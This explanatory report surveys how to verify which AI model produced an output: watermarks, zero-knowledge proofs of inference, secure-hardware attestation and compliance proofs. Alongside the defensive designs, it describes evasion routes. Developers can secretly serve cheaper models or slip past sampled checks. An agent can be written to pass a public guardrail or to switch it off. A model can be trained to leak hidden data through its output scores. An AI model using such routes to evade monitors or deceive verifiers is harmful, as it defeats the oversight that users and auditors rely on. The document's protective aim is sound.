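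Lee and colleagues designed the scheme to settle disputes, not to provide anonymity. The creator has to publish the identifier, but it needn't be a name. An artist could register a commitment to their name and open it years later. Until then, the image wouldn't reveal which identifier produced it, provided the artist kept the random number private. To claim the image, the artist would have to reveal the prompt and settings, and any other image claimed under the same identifier would be linked to it.

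This works only if the creator can set the seed, as people who run Stable Diffusion on their own computers can. The proof of authorship shows only that the creator made the image with that model, and they may have copied the prompt from someone else.

### What a detection proves

A detected watermark means that a particular developer's model was probably involved. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. A translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout, even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word of the translation.

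Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, objected that Claude's mark covers corrected grammar, which the EU's marking duty exempts. A few corrections usually contain too few word choices for the detector to notice, which weakens the objection. But Anthropic draws no clear line between light and heavy editing, and a writer who accepts many suggestions could go from one to the other without knowing.

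A mark also does not show that the model wrote every word. If a marked article states that guards did not strike a prisoner, someone without the key or access to a detector can delete "not", and the rest of the article will still trigger the detector.

A missing mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The text may be too short for the mark to be detected, or someone may have paraphrased it or used a model that adds no mark. False alarms also matter when someone checks many texts. If a detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 texts written by people, a newspaper that tests 10,000 letters written by people should expect about ten false alarms.

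Suppose the prison source sends the newsroom a prisoner's statement that Claude translated. Anthropic's mark wouldn't identify the source. But if the newsroom published the translation, the prison's management could ask a friendly media outlet to run the detector, then correctly announce that AI was involved. Many readers would conclude that the statement was fake. The newsroom could prevent that by publishing the original alongside the translation, unless the original's wording or dialect would identify the prisoner.

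## Proving mathematically which model produced an output

A watermark suggests that a developer's model had a part in writing a text. A proof of inference (running a trained model to get an answer) establishes that one particular model, given one particular prompt, returns exactly that text. The developer can make the proof without revealing the model's weights. By late 2026, the fastest published systems took roughly 40 to 90 times as long to prove a large model's answer as to produce it.

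Customers have several reasons to want proof of which model produced an output. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a service that routes requests between models may secretly substitute a cheaper one, and an attacker may tamper with the text on its way to the user. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways the developer could save money that customers would struggle to notice, such as skipping some of the model's layers, dropping the early part of a long conversation or returning a stored answer to a similar question.

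### The exact claim

The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. For each answer, it then proves this statement:

I know weights W that match the published commitment, and M(W, x, r) = y.

Here M is the program that runs the model, x is the prompt, r is the random number used to choose between possible words, and y is the answer. W stays secret. The prompt can be public, or the developer can keep it hidden and publish a commitment to it. A customer could then show someone the answer and its proof without revealing the prompt.

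A hidden prompt weakens the claim, because it might be "Repeat the following article word for word", which would make almost any model return any text, including one that a person wrote. The prover can fix this by making part of the prompt public. Suppose the newsroom uses a model to translate a prisoner's statement and can't publish the original, because the dialect would identify the prisoner. The newsroom could reveal the instruction "Translate this statement into English" in the proof and hide the statement. Readers would learn that the published text is the model's exact translation of some hidden original, but not that a prisoner wrote the original.

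Developers often add their own instructions before the user's prompt. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the customer must see these instructions too, and should reject a proof that covers a longer prompt than the one they know about. Song's design instead lets the developer commit to the instructions once and keep them hidden.

### Fixing the random number and the rounding

Suppose a hospital asks a model how serious a drug's side effects are. At one point the model gives "mild" a weight of 50, "moderate" 30 and "severe" 20. A random number from 0 to 99 decides the word: 0 to 49 gives "mild", 50 to 79 gives "moderate", and 80 to 99 gives "severe". If the developer could choose the number, it could pick the word it preferred and still truthfully prove that the model can produce that word.

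In Sable, the customer sends a fresh random number with the prompt. The program hashes this number with the weight commitment, the prompt and the settings to get r, so neither side can choose the result. A developer could still refuse to answer until a customer's number happened to give a result it liked, so Solberg suggests that customers count refusals. The proof also covers the rule for when the model stops writing. Otherwise, the first half of a genuine answer would pass as a complete one, and a developer could leave out a warning at the end.

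M must also give the same result every time, which ordinary AI software doesn't guarantee. AI chips use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the chip adds from left to right, because it rounds away each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 101. The order can depend on how many requests the chip is handling at once. A tiny difference can change one word, which then affects every word after it. Solberg therefore converts the model to whole numbers and specifies how to round at every step.

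### Why checking can be cheaper than running

Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. A typical layer takes a grid A of activations (the numbers the model has calculated so far) and multiplies it by a grid B of weights to get a new grid C. For example:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]

B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

A verifier could check C by doing the whole multiplication again. It is quicker to pick a random list of numbers v, multiply both sides by it and compare. With v = (1, 2):

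Bv = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23)

A(Bv) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143)

Cv = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143)

The two results agree. If the developer had claimed 51 instead of 50, Cv would have been (63, 145) and the check would have failed.

The check saves no work on grids this small. But the model Solberg tested has 32 billion parameters (individual weights) and layers 5,120 numbers wide. Multiplying two 5,120-by-5,120 grids in the usual way takes 134 billion multiplications, while the check takes 79 million.

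The developer must commit to C before the verifier picks v, because a developer who knew that v would be (1, 2) could change the top row of C from (19, 22) to (21, 21), which also gives 63. If the verifier picks the entries of v at random from the numbers modulo a prime of about two billion, a false C has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing.

This check hides nothing. The verifier needs the weights in B, and also the activations in A, which could reveal the prompt.

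### From the check to a zero-knowledge proof

Sumcheck, the technique inside Longfellow, lets the verifier check the multiplication without seeing either grid. The prover first turns each grid into a formula. If we number the rows and columns 0 and 1, the entries of A are 1 + 2i + k for row i and column k, and the entries of B are 5 + 2k + j for row k and column j. The formula for C is 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij. These formulas also have values for numbers other than 0 and 1, and the multiplication rule still holds there:

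C(i, j) = A(i, 0) × B(0, j) + A(i, 1) × B(1, j)

1. The verifier picks a random i = 2 and j = 3, for which C(2, 3) = 19 + 48 + 9 + 24 = 100.
2. The prover has to show that the two products on the right add up to 100. It sends A(2, k) × B(k, 3) as an expression, 40 + 18k + 2k². The verifier tries k = 0 and k = 1, gets 40 and 60, and confirms that they add up to 100.
3. The verifier picks a random k = 4, for which the expression gives 144.
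4. The prover states that A(2, 4) is 9 and B(4, 3) is 16. The verifier confirms that 9 × 16 = 144.

At a width of 5,120, it would take 13 rounds to reduce the claim about the whole multiplication to a claim about two numbers.

The prover now has to show that the two numbers are right. For B(4, 3), it uses the published commitment to prove that the committed weights give 16. A(2, 4) depends on activations from the previous layer, so the prover repeats the process for that layer. It works backwards from the answer until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier can check directly or against a commitment. The Fiat–Shamir transformation lets the prover do all this without a live exchange with the verifier.

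The verifier can still learn a little about the activations and the weights from the numbers 9 and 16. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the prover can hide such numbers behind random masks, as in Schnorr's protocol, or send only commitments to them, as in Longfellow.

Sable leaves this step out. Each of its proofs opens small random pieces of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would let an outsider reconstruct the whole model. Sable therefore suits only models whose weights are already public. Allen and colleagues note that people in cryptocurrency often use "zero-knowledge" for any short proof of a calculation, so a developer with secret weights should check that a system hides them.

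### Why rounding and non-linear steps are expensive

Between multiplications, a model applies functions that can't easily be written as sums and products. One common example, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains that provers usually handle such functions with a lookup table. The table for ReLU pairs −2 with 0, −1 with 0, 1 with 1, and so on, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. A prover that cheated by turning −1 into 1 would need to pair −1 with 1, and the table doesn't contain that pair.

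Rounding needs lookups too. Sable's weights are whole numbers from −127 to 127, but the sums inside a layer can exceed 500 million, so the model has to scale them down and round them before the next layer. To prove that 1,234 rounds down to 12 hundreds, the prover supplies the remainder, 34. It shows that 12 × 100 + 34 = 1,234 and looks up 34 in a table of the numbers from 0 to 99. Without the lookup, the prover could claim 11 hundreds with a remainder of 134. For an input and answer totalling 4,096 tokens, Sable's proof contains about 108 billion lookups.

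Proof systems also work modulo a prime number, and a small prime makes them much faster. But modulo 101, for instance, 105 and 4 are the same number, so a cheat could swap them. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, only a few times larger than the sums it handles. Solberg keeps every intermediate value below a fixed limit and makes the proof enforce that limit. Higher precision would break those limits or require more lookups.

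The amount of data is another problem. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a proof has to account for every intermediate value, and the prover must commit to many of them. For 16,384 tokens, Sable commits to about 600 billion values for a model with only 32.5 billion weights. These values don't fit in the computer's memory, so the prover works on one layer at a time and recalculates values when it needs them again.

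### How fast proofs have become

In 2024, a system called zkLLM proved that an output came from a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof for 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, after a one-time 986-second commitment to the weights. ZKML, published the same year, translated models into circuits for a general-purpose proof system.

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to stop providers from quietly serving smaller models. The system took 21.8 seconds on an ordinary server processor to prove that an answer came from GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reported a proving time of 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core.

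Progress was uneven in early 2026. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described zero-knowledge checking as thousands of times slower than running the model. In March, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the time at hundreds of seconds per query in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. That month, *NanoZK* (2026) projected a time of about two minutes for GPT-2, based on smaller tests.

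The computation needed for proofs fell sharply in the second half of the year. In August, the start-up Attestable announced alpha results of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion parameters, and Solberg released Sable. Both are open source.

The table uses figures from Xia and colleagues for the first four systems and from Solberg and Song for the rest. Token counts include the prompt for zkLLM, FlashProve and Sable. The hardware and the statements proved also differ, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

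| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token | Proof size | Checking time | Proving time compared with running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 0.39 s | Under 0.2 MB | – | – |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | Server processor | About 0.7 s | – | – | – |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | Server processor | 0.34 s | – | 1 to 3.7 s | – |
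| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 | 0.019 s | 5 to 8 MB | – | – |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.2 billion | One H100 | 0.009 s | 18.8 MB | – | 71 to 93 times |
| Sable (2026), 4,096 tokens | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 0.023 s | 141 MB | 19 s | 50 times |
| Sable (2026), 16,384 tokens | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 0.024 s | 362 MB | 40 s | 41 times |

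Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM after adjusting for model size and length. Solberg notes that part of the speedup comes from a newer processor with 3.5 times as many cores. Unlike zkLLM, Sable also skips the work of hiding the weights.

FlashProve hides the weights and is the fastest per token, but its proofs cover less of each answer. By default, each proof checks only that one token is the model's top choice after a 1,024-token text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer by a looser standard. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random word choices and would accept an answer that the developer had cut short as complete. Sable covers the whole answer, including the random choices and the ending. A developer with a secret model would need both FlashProve's privacy and Sable's coverage.

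A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at rental prices for its graphics processor, while running the model for the same text costs about 0.13 cents. Few companies would pay that for every chat, but the cost is trivial for a disputed medical answer or a regulator's spot check. The proof is also far larger than the text it covers. Solberg plans to shrink it by making a second proof that someone has correctly checked the first.

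### The proved model and the served model

Both new systems prove the computation of a whole-number version of the model, which doesn't behave exactly like the original. Solberg compared the two versions of Qwen2.5 at nearly 300,000 positions in a standard collection of texts, and their top choices for the next token matched 86.3% of the time. The whole-number version scored slightly lower than the original on test questions, with 81.8% against 83.2% on a general knowledge exam and 88.0% against 88.6% on school mathematics. FlashProve's version agreed with its original at 91% to 93% of positions.

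A developer that serves the original model therefore can't always prove an honest answer using the whole-number version. Song argues that these failures also leak information, because whether a proof succeeds depends on hidden numbers inside the model. An outsider could send many prompts, record which proofs fail and learn something about the secret model.

Solberg's solution is to serve the whole-number version to everyone, which removes the mismatch but leaves the developer with a slightly less accurate model. In tests, this version generated text at about the same speed as a standard compressed version when serving one user, and at 79% of that speed when serving 32.

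Song proposes proving the original calculation instead, allowing for small rounding errors. The developer records the calculation as it runs and commits to the record. A hash of the commitment then determines which random pieces the developer must prove. With 315 pieces, a developer that got at least half the calculation wrong would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing, even if it could retry 2⁶⁴ times.

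However, random checks at these settings would let a developer skip just under half of the work on every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would take 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving. Song expects cheats to make large, simple changes such as swapping the whole model, which the looser setting would catch. That is a reasonable assumption about cost-cutting, but it doesn't cover a developer that has studied the proof system. The prototype has also produced proofs only for small models so far. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor and used 153 samples.

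### Connecting a commitment to a name

Suppose the hospital receives fifty answers, each with a valid proof under the same commitment. It then knows that the same model wrote all of them, but not the model's name or whether anyone has tested it.

If a model's weights are public, anyone can download them and recompute Sable's commitment. The hospital could then confirm that the commitment belongs to Qwen2.5 without trusting the company running the model. Solberg insists that customers get the commitment from a public registry or compute it themselves, never from the server they are checking.

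Someone has to vouch for a commitment to secret weights. The developer could sign it, but that would reveal its name. An auditor could instead test the model, confirm that the commitment matches it, and include the commitment in a signed credential. The hospital would check the credential and the proof, and learn that the answer came from a model that passed the audit. A regulator could attach a licence in the same way. Proofs about the audit could reduce how much the auditor has to see, but they are a separate problem.

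A commitment that never changes also links every proof made under it, as a reused credential does. In principle, the developer could use the methods for anonymous credentials to keep the commitment hidden and prove that the answer came from some model whose commitment the auditor had signed. The anonymity set would then be every developer with a model on the auditor's list.

The proof may narrow the set of possible developers. The verifier normally needs to know the model's shape, such as the number and width of its layers, and few developers may have a model of that shape. Song treats the shape as a secret to protect, but the current design reveals the model's rough size and does not yet hide its type. Solberg's customers also have to turn their text into tokens using the model's vocabulary, which could identify the developer if no one else uses that vocabulary.

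### Serving another model to everyone else

Each proof covers only one answer, so a developer could commit to its best model, prove that this model produced every answer it gives auditors, and serve a cheaper model to customers who never ask for proof. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare this kind of deception to the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which cars ran differently during official tests.

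Proving every answer would prevent this, but it would take 40 to 90 times as much computation as producing the answers. Random checks take much less. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe IMMACULATE, a system that makes full proofs for a random sample of requests and links the rest in a chain of hashes, so the developer can't change them afterwards.

If a developer swaps in a different model for one answer in ten, and outsiders demand proofs for 100 answers chosen at random, the chance that all 100 came from the claimed model is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If the developer swaps only one answer in a hundred, the swaps go undetected 37% of the time, so catching rarer swaps reliably takes a larger sample. Proving one answer in every hundred would raise the developer's computing bill by about half if a proof costs 50 times as much to compute as an answer.

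These checks work only if the developer can't tell which answers people will check. It should therefore sign each answer, together with the weight commitment, as it sends it, and only then learn whether the customer wants a proof. Otherwise it could deny having sent an answer from a cheaper model, or switch to the committed model when it recognised an auditor's account. Refusing to prove a signed answer has to count as failing the check. The signing key could belong to an anonymous credential, so the signature needn't reveal the developer's name.

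As with the keys in Privacy Pass, everyone has to see the same commitment. Otherwise a developer could answer the public with a cheaper model and give valid proofs under that model's commitment. A public list matching each commitment to its product would expose this. But a developer may have good reasons to list several models under one product, such as sending easy questions to a smaller model. A valid proof would then show only that one of the listed models wrote the answer, and customers would have to check the commitment to see whether they got the model they paid for.

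## Using secure hardware to vouch for a model

A mathematical proof takes 40 to 90 times as much computation as the answer it covers. A developer can produce evidence with much less computation by running its model in secure hardware, a chip area that runs code in isolation. The chip signs a report of which program it ran, and the program adds hashes of the weights, the prompt and the answer. In published tests, this slowed models by 1% to 40%. But anyone relying on the report has to trust the chip's maker, and the report may reveal where the developer runs its model and on which machine.

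### How a chip vouches for a model

Suppose the developer rents a server for the model that its auditor tested. The server's processor can run a confidential virtual machine, a protected area with its own operating system, and it encrypts that area's memory with keys that the cloud company never has. The developer puts a small open-source program there to run the model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use essentially this procedure:

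1. The chip hashes the program as it loads.
2. The program generates a key pair and asks the chip for a report. The report contains the program's hash and the new public key, and the chip signs it with a private key that the chip's maker has certified.
3. The developer checks the report, encrypts the weights so that only the program's private key can unlock them, and uploads them. The cloud company can copy the encrypted file but can't read it.
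4. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and hashes them.
5. The hospital sends a prompt and the model answers it. The program hashes the prompt and the answer, and the chip signs a second report that contains these hashes, the hash of the weights and the hash of the program.

The hospital then checks that:

- the signature traces back to the chip maker's certificate;
- the program's hash matches the published one, which anyone can recalculate from the source code;
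- the prompt and answer match their hashes, and the hash of the weights matches the one in the auditor's credential.

If the developer swapped in a cheaper model, the hash of the weights would change. If the developer rewrote the program to report a false hash of the weights, the program's own hash would change.

The chip's signature covers the program and any values the program passes to it. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* that a verifier can believe those values only because the program's code is public and shows how they are calculated. The hospital also needs to know that the report is new. In *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), the party requesting a report sends a random challenge, which the program includes in the signed data.

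A large model also needs graphics processors, which the main processor's protection doesn't cover by default. Nvidia's H100 and its successors have a confidential mode for this. The graphics processor signs a report about its own firmware and settings, and sets up an encrypted channel with the virtual machine for sending the weights. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that the weights are unencrypted in the graphics processor's memory, where access controls keep the cloud company out. The paper also describes a gap on servers where several customers share linked graphics processors. The cloud company runs the software that manages the links, and customers' reports don't yet cover that software.

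### Private Cloud Compute

Apple runs the best-known system of this kind. Its Private Cloud Compute servers handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 announcement, describes how a phone decides whether to trust a server:

1. Apple publishes the hash of every software release in a public log that nobody can edit without detection.
2. The phone checks the certificates and reports of a few available servers.
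3. It encrypts the request so that only servers running software from the log can read it.

Apple therefore can't quietly switch to software that copies people's requests, because phones would refuse to send requests to servers running it. The servers have no remote login or general logging, and they delete each request after answering it. Another company relays the requests to hide the phone's internet address. To show that it is entitled to the service, the phone presents a single-use token that Apple signed without seeing, much as in Privacy Pass. These measures protect the user, while Apple openly runs the service under its own name.

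Apple promises to publish every production release of the software for outsiders to inspect, within 90 days of logging it or once an update is available, whichever is sooner. It also provides tools for running a simulated server on a Mac and pays rewards for finding security flaws. But Apple publishes the source code of only some security-critical parts, including, according to SecurityWeek, the component that checks servers' reports and the one that enforces the log on users' devices. Researchers can study the rest only as compiled software, which is much harder to read. Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) point out in *πCreds* that users must therefore trust Apple's internal checks of the unreleased source code.

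In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and Nvidia graphics processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a second public record that lists every Google machine in the system. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, phones rely on reports from at least two independent manufacturers. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

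### How much it slows a model down

The graphics processor does arithmetic almost as fast in confidential mode as outside it. Yin and Wang measured 99.8% of normal speed on Nvidia's B300. The delays come from encrypting the commands and data that pass between the graphics processor and the CPU, so they depend heavily on how the software uses that connection.

Asad and Grunseid (2026) isolated this effect in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Their test program sent about 181 commands for each step of text generation. A step took 2.6 milliseconds normally and 6.4 in confidential mode, because every command took about 12 microseconds longer to send and copying data also took longer. When they bundled the commands into one, a step took 2.5 milliseconds normally and 2.6 in confidential mode.

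The same contrast appears in full systems. On Nvidia's B200, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 1% to 3% of normal speed with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard settings. On the B300, Yin and Wang measured losses of 13% to 27%, and recovered more than half of one of them by changing a single setting. Both teams work for companies that sell confidential computing, so they have a reason to look for good results.

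*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that throughput fell by 4% to 8% on the older H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found drops of about 15% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 30-billion-parameter one in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first word.

All of these costs are far smaller than the cost of a mathematical proof. If confidential mode cut throughput by 20%, each answer would cost about 25% more to produce, whereas proving it would cost at least 40 times as much as producing it. A developer could therefore afford to run every answer in confidential mode, which would stop it from using the audited model only for customers who ask for proof. Training is affordable too, since confidential mode slowed it by 10% to 13% on eight B200s in Asad and Grunseid's tests.

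### Audits and model cards with a chip's signature

An audit usually requires one side to show its secrets to the other. If the auditor hands over its test questions, the developer can train the model on them, and if the developer hands over its weights, the auditor could leak them. In Attestable Audits, both sides send encrypted files to the protected program. It runs the test in a sealed-off compartment, so that neither side's files can interfere with the program, and releases a single score. The chip signs a report linking the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and the program publishes the report in a public log. When someone later uses the model, each answer comes with a report that includes the model's hash and score.

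Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which required running the model on an ordinary processor. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compressed to fit the available memory, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests. It scored 51.4% on a general knowledge exam, against 58.9% for a less compressed version on a graphics processor. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one and $0.12 on the graphics processor. Using an ordinary processor thus raised the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave roughly doubled it again. Slowdowns measured since then suggest that confidential graphics processors would remove nearly all of the extra cost.

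A model card is a document in which a developer states facts about a model, such as its training data and test scores. *Laminator* (2024) introduced cards signed by secure hardware, but it used an older type of Intel enclave that can't handle large language models. Chantasantitam and colleagues extended the idea to these models using an Intel confidential virtual machine and an Nvidia H100. A training report includes hashes of the dataset, the settings and the finished model. A test report includes hashes of the model, the questions and the score. A verifier can combine the two reports if the model's hash is the same in both.

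Training datasets often don't fit in protected memory, so the program reads records from an ordinary disk in random order. Someone who controls the server could alter a record just before the program reads it. To catch this, the program hashes each record it reads together with the record's position in the dataset, then multiplies the hashes modulo a large prime. For example, using small numbers, three records that hash to 3, 5 and 7 give a product of 105, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. Reading the records in a different order gives the same result. If someone replaced the last record with one that hashes to 8, the product would be 120 and the remainder would be 5 instead of 13, which would expose the change.

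These measurements added less than 11% to the time of common operations, on top of the overhead of confidential mode. The slowdown was greater for tasks that do little with each record. Calculating statistics for a large book collection took 9.6 hours instead of 5.5 when the data stayed on disk, though the hashing took only seconds when the collection fit in memory.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

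Jin and colleagues use attestation to make a narrower claim about AI agents, models that can use tools and act for someone. Developers often promise that a guardrail, which filters unsafe requests and answers, checks everything their agent does. In this system, the guardrail is part of the public program that the chip hashes. The developer then loads its private agent as secret data, and the agent's messages have to pass through the guardrail.

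The prototype took 25% to 38% longer to run the guardrail and write answers than an unprotected version. Each report took a tenth of a second to make and 5 milliseconds to check. Jin and colleagues simulated 210 attacks that changed the guardrail's code, the report or the agent's answer, and the verification step detected all of them.

A valid report doesn't mean the agent is safe. The content filter in the tests caught only 54% of unsafe material. Because its code is public, a dishonest developer can study it and write an agent that gets past it. An agent that can run commands inside the protected area might switch the guardrail off, so Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the secret part to text instructions. The prototype also sends requests to GPT-5.1, which runs elsewhere, so the report covers the guardrail but not the model.

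### πCreds: credentials written by a model

Some facts are hard to test with a fixed program. A customer may want to know whether a company's private software really deletes credit card numbers, which takes someone who can read the code and understand it. In πCreds, a language model inside secure hardware does the reading. An online company could use it in three steps:

1. The company submits its private code to a protected program that contains the model.
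2. The model reviews the code against a published question, and the program signs a credential with the model's conclusion and the hash of the code.
3. When a customer connects to the service, the service's own hardware report shows the hash of the code it is running. The customer checks that it matches the hash in the credential.

πCreds can also issue credentials about people. The program logs in to someone's bank or email account, fetches the documents, and states only the conclusion, for instance that the person has had a stable income for a year. Breckenridge and colleagues' prototype runs on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud. It correctly flagged a secret access key and a database vulnerability that they had planted in a small web server, without showing the code to the user.

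The hardware shows that the model reached a conclusion, but not that the conclusion is right. Breckenridge and colleagues tested how far a cheat could skew a credential that rates a shopper's knowledge of electronics from 0 to 10, based on past purchases. For honest shoppers, the rating was on average 0.45 points from the nearest rating by three leading models. A cheat who bought $20 of carefully chosen products pushed it 1.24 points away, and $100 pushed it 1.75 points away. The researchers left attacks on code reviews to future work. A developer chooses the comments and file names in its own code, so it may have more ways to mislead the model than a shopper does.

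The model could also leak secrets. If the verifier supplies the model, it could train the model to give women scores ending in 0 and men scores ending in 5, which would look normal to the shopper. In tests, this method revealed the shopper's gender correctly 55% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model free to output anything revealed it 97% to 100% of the time. A written review gives the model more freedom than a score does, so a hostile reviewer could hide more of a developer's private code in it.

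### What the report gives away

A hardware report hides the weights but can still help identify the developer. In the πCreds prototype, Google signs the statement about which program ran, and Amazon signs the reports from its enclaves. If only one of the developers in the hospital's comparison rents servers from Google, Google's signature identifies that developer.

The report can also identify the machine. Intel's current certificates are specific to each processor, and Apple issues one for each server. If the developer uses the same machine to answer both the hospital and an insurer, the hospital and insurer can compare reports and see that the answers have the same source. Intel's anonymous attestation scheme would have prevented this, but Intel has shut down the service that supported it.

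The program's hash is a third clue, because a developer that writes its own program gets a unique hash. If the source code is public, the code itself may show who wrote it. The developer can avoid this by using a common open-source program and loading its weights afterwards, so that every developer using that program has the same hash. The weights also have a hash, which links all of the model's answers, as a fixed commitment does in a mathematical proof.

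The developer could avoid all three problems by not showing the report to the hospital. If the hospital trusts an auditor, the auditor could check the report and sign an anonymous credential for the developer to show instead. Alternatively, the developer could prove in zero knowledge that it holds a valid report for an approved program and approved weights, much as Longfellow does with identity documents. That proof would cover only a few hashes and signatures, not the model's calculation, so it should take far less computation than a proof of inference. However, hiding which chip produced the report makes it harder to exclude a compromised one, as Intel found when attackers extracted its anonymous keys.

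### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that place a small device between a server's processor and its memory. The most serious, TEE.fail, works against current Intel and AMD servers. The researchers recorded the encrypted data and used it to recover secrets from the protected area, including the keys that sign reports. Someone with such a key can sign a report for a program that never ran. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers said the attack also breaks Nvidia's reports, which depend on the same confidential virtual machines.

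Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that attacks using a physical device on the memory are outside the scope of Intel's protections. AMD's response, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), takes the same position and says AMD does not plan a fix.

That answer may satisfy a bank that rents servers in a guarded data centre and worries about hackers, but it is much less reassuring to our hospital, because the developer itself might cheat and can open the case of any server it owns. The hospital should give more weight to a report from a cloud company that has no stake in the developer's success, although that means learning which cloud company it is. Even then, a developer could use a key stolen from another machine. Apple's public list of approved machines helps, since a key from an unlisted machine is useless, but identifying each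 machine to check it against the list removes the chip's anonymity. A proof that the chip is on the list, without revealing which one it is, would rule out unlisted machines and keep the chip anonymous.

Attacks on secure hardware don't always require physical access. Researchers showed in 2026 that a cloud operator who controls the software around an Intel confidential virtual machine can learn about the machine's activity by observing its traces in shared parts of the processor. This mainly threatens the secrecy of a developer's model weights and its users' prompts.

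Apple prepares for some attacks to succeed. It takes detailed images of a server's components before sealing it, to spot later tampering. Each phone encrypts its request for only a few servers, which Apple's system picks without knowing who the user is. An attacker who broke into one server could read only a small share of requests and couldn't target a particular person. These precautions limit the harm to users' privacy but don't help a verifier who receives a forged report. Breckenridge and colleagues note that a credential from a compromised machine remains valid after the attack ends.

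### Trusting a manufacturer or trusting mathematics

A hospital that accepts a hardware report trusts Intel, AMD, Amazon or Nvidia to have designed the chip well, kept its signing keys safe and certified only real chips. A manufacturer could also sign a false report itself, perhaps under pressure from a government. With a mathematical proof, the hospital relies on the difficulty of certain calculations and on the software that checks the proof. That software can have mistakes, but anyone can look for them, and a developer can't forge a proof by physically tampering with a server.

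Secure hardware has advantages besides cost. It runs the model with its ordinary rounding, so the developer can vouch for the version it sells, whereas Sable and FlashProve prove answers from a slightly different whole-number version. It can also hide the prompt from the developer, because the protected program can receive the prompt encrypted and keep no copy. A developer making a mathematical proof has to see the prompt to run the model.

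Using hardware from several manufacturers reduces the need to trust any one of them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on different makers' hardware and letting each verifier choose which report to believe. A cheater would have to break every type of chip to fool a verifier who insisted on matching reports from all of them. But the weights would then be on every machine, and breaking one chip would be enough to leak them. A developer with secret weights may prefer the approach Apple takes with its most sensitive components, where a single machine needs reports from two manufacturers.

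A developer could also combine the two kinds of evidence by attaching a hardware report to every answer and making a mathematical proof for the few that the hospital picks at random afterwards. Forging reports would then be risky, because a cheaper model's answer would fail the mathematical check if the hospital picked it. The developer would have to serve the whole-number version of its model to everyone so that honest answers always passed.

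## Proving that an AI system meets a rule without opening it up

With a mathematical proof or a hardware report, the hospital can check which model answered it. It may care more about whether the model meets a rule, such as refusing enough dangerous requests or being trained without medical records. Today it would usually have to rely on a model card for this. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that a model card is a disclosure and does not cryptographically guarantee that the deployed model matches it. A developer can instead prove some of these claims without showing its weights or data. But a model can pass such a proof and still break the rule, as researchers showed in July 2026.

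### Rules that a proof can express

A proof of compliance works like a proof of inference, except that it shows a particular program returns "pass" when run on the committed weights. The program may also take the training data or a set of test questions as input. This method therefore works only for rules that a program can check.

| Rule | What the developer can prove | What a person still has to judge |
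|---|---|---|
| Score at least 95% on a safety test | The committed model reaches that score | Whether the test measures safety |
| Approve men and women at similar rates | The gap is below a limit for a given set of applicants | Whether this is the right measure, and whether the applicants are typical |
| Use no works from a given list in training | No training record matches an entry on the list | What counts as a match, for example a paraphrase |
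| Train with a method that protects privacy | The training followed that method on the committed data | Whether the data is genuine |
| Manage risks adequately | Only that an auditor signed a finding | The whole question |

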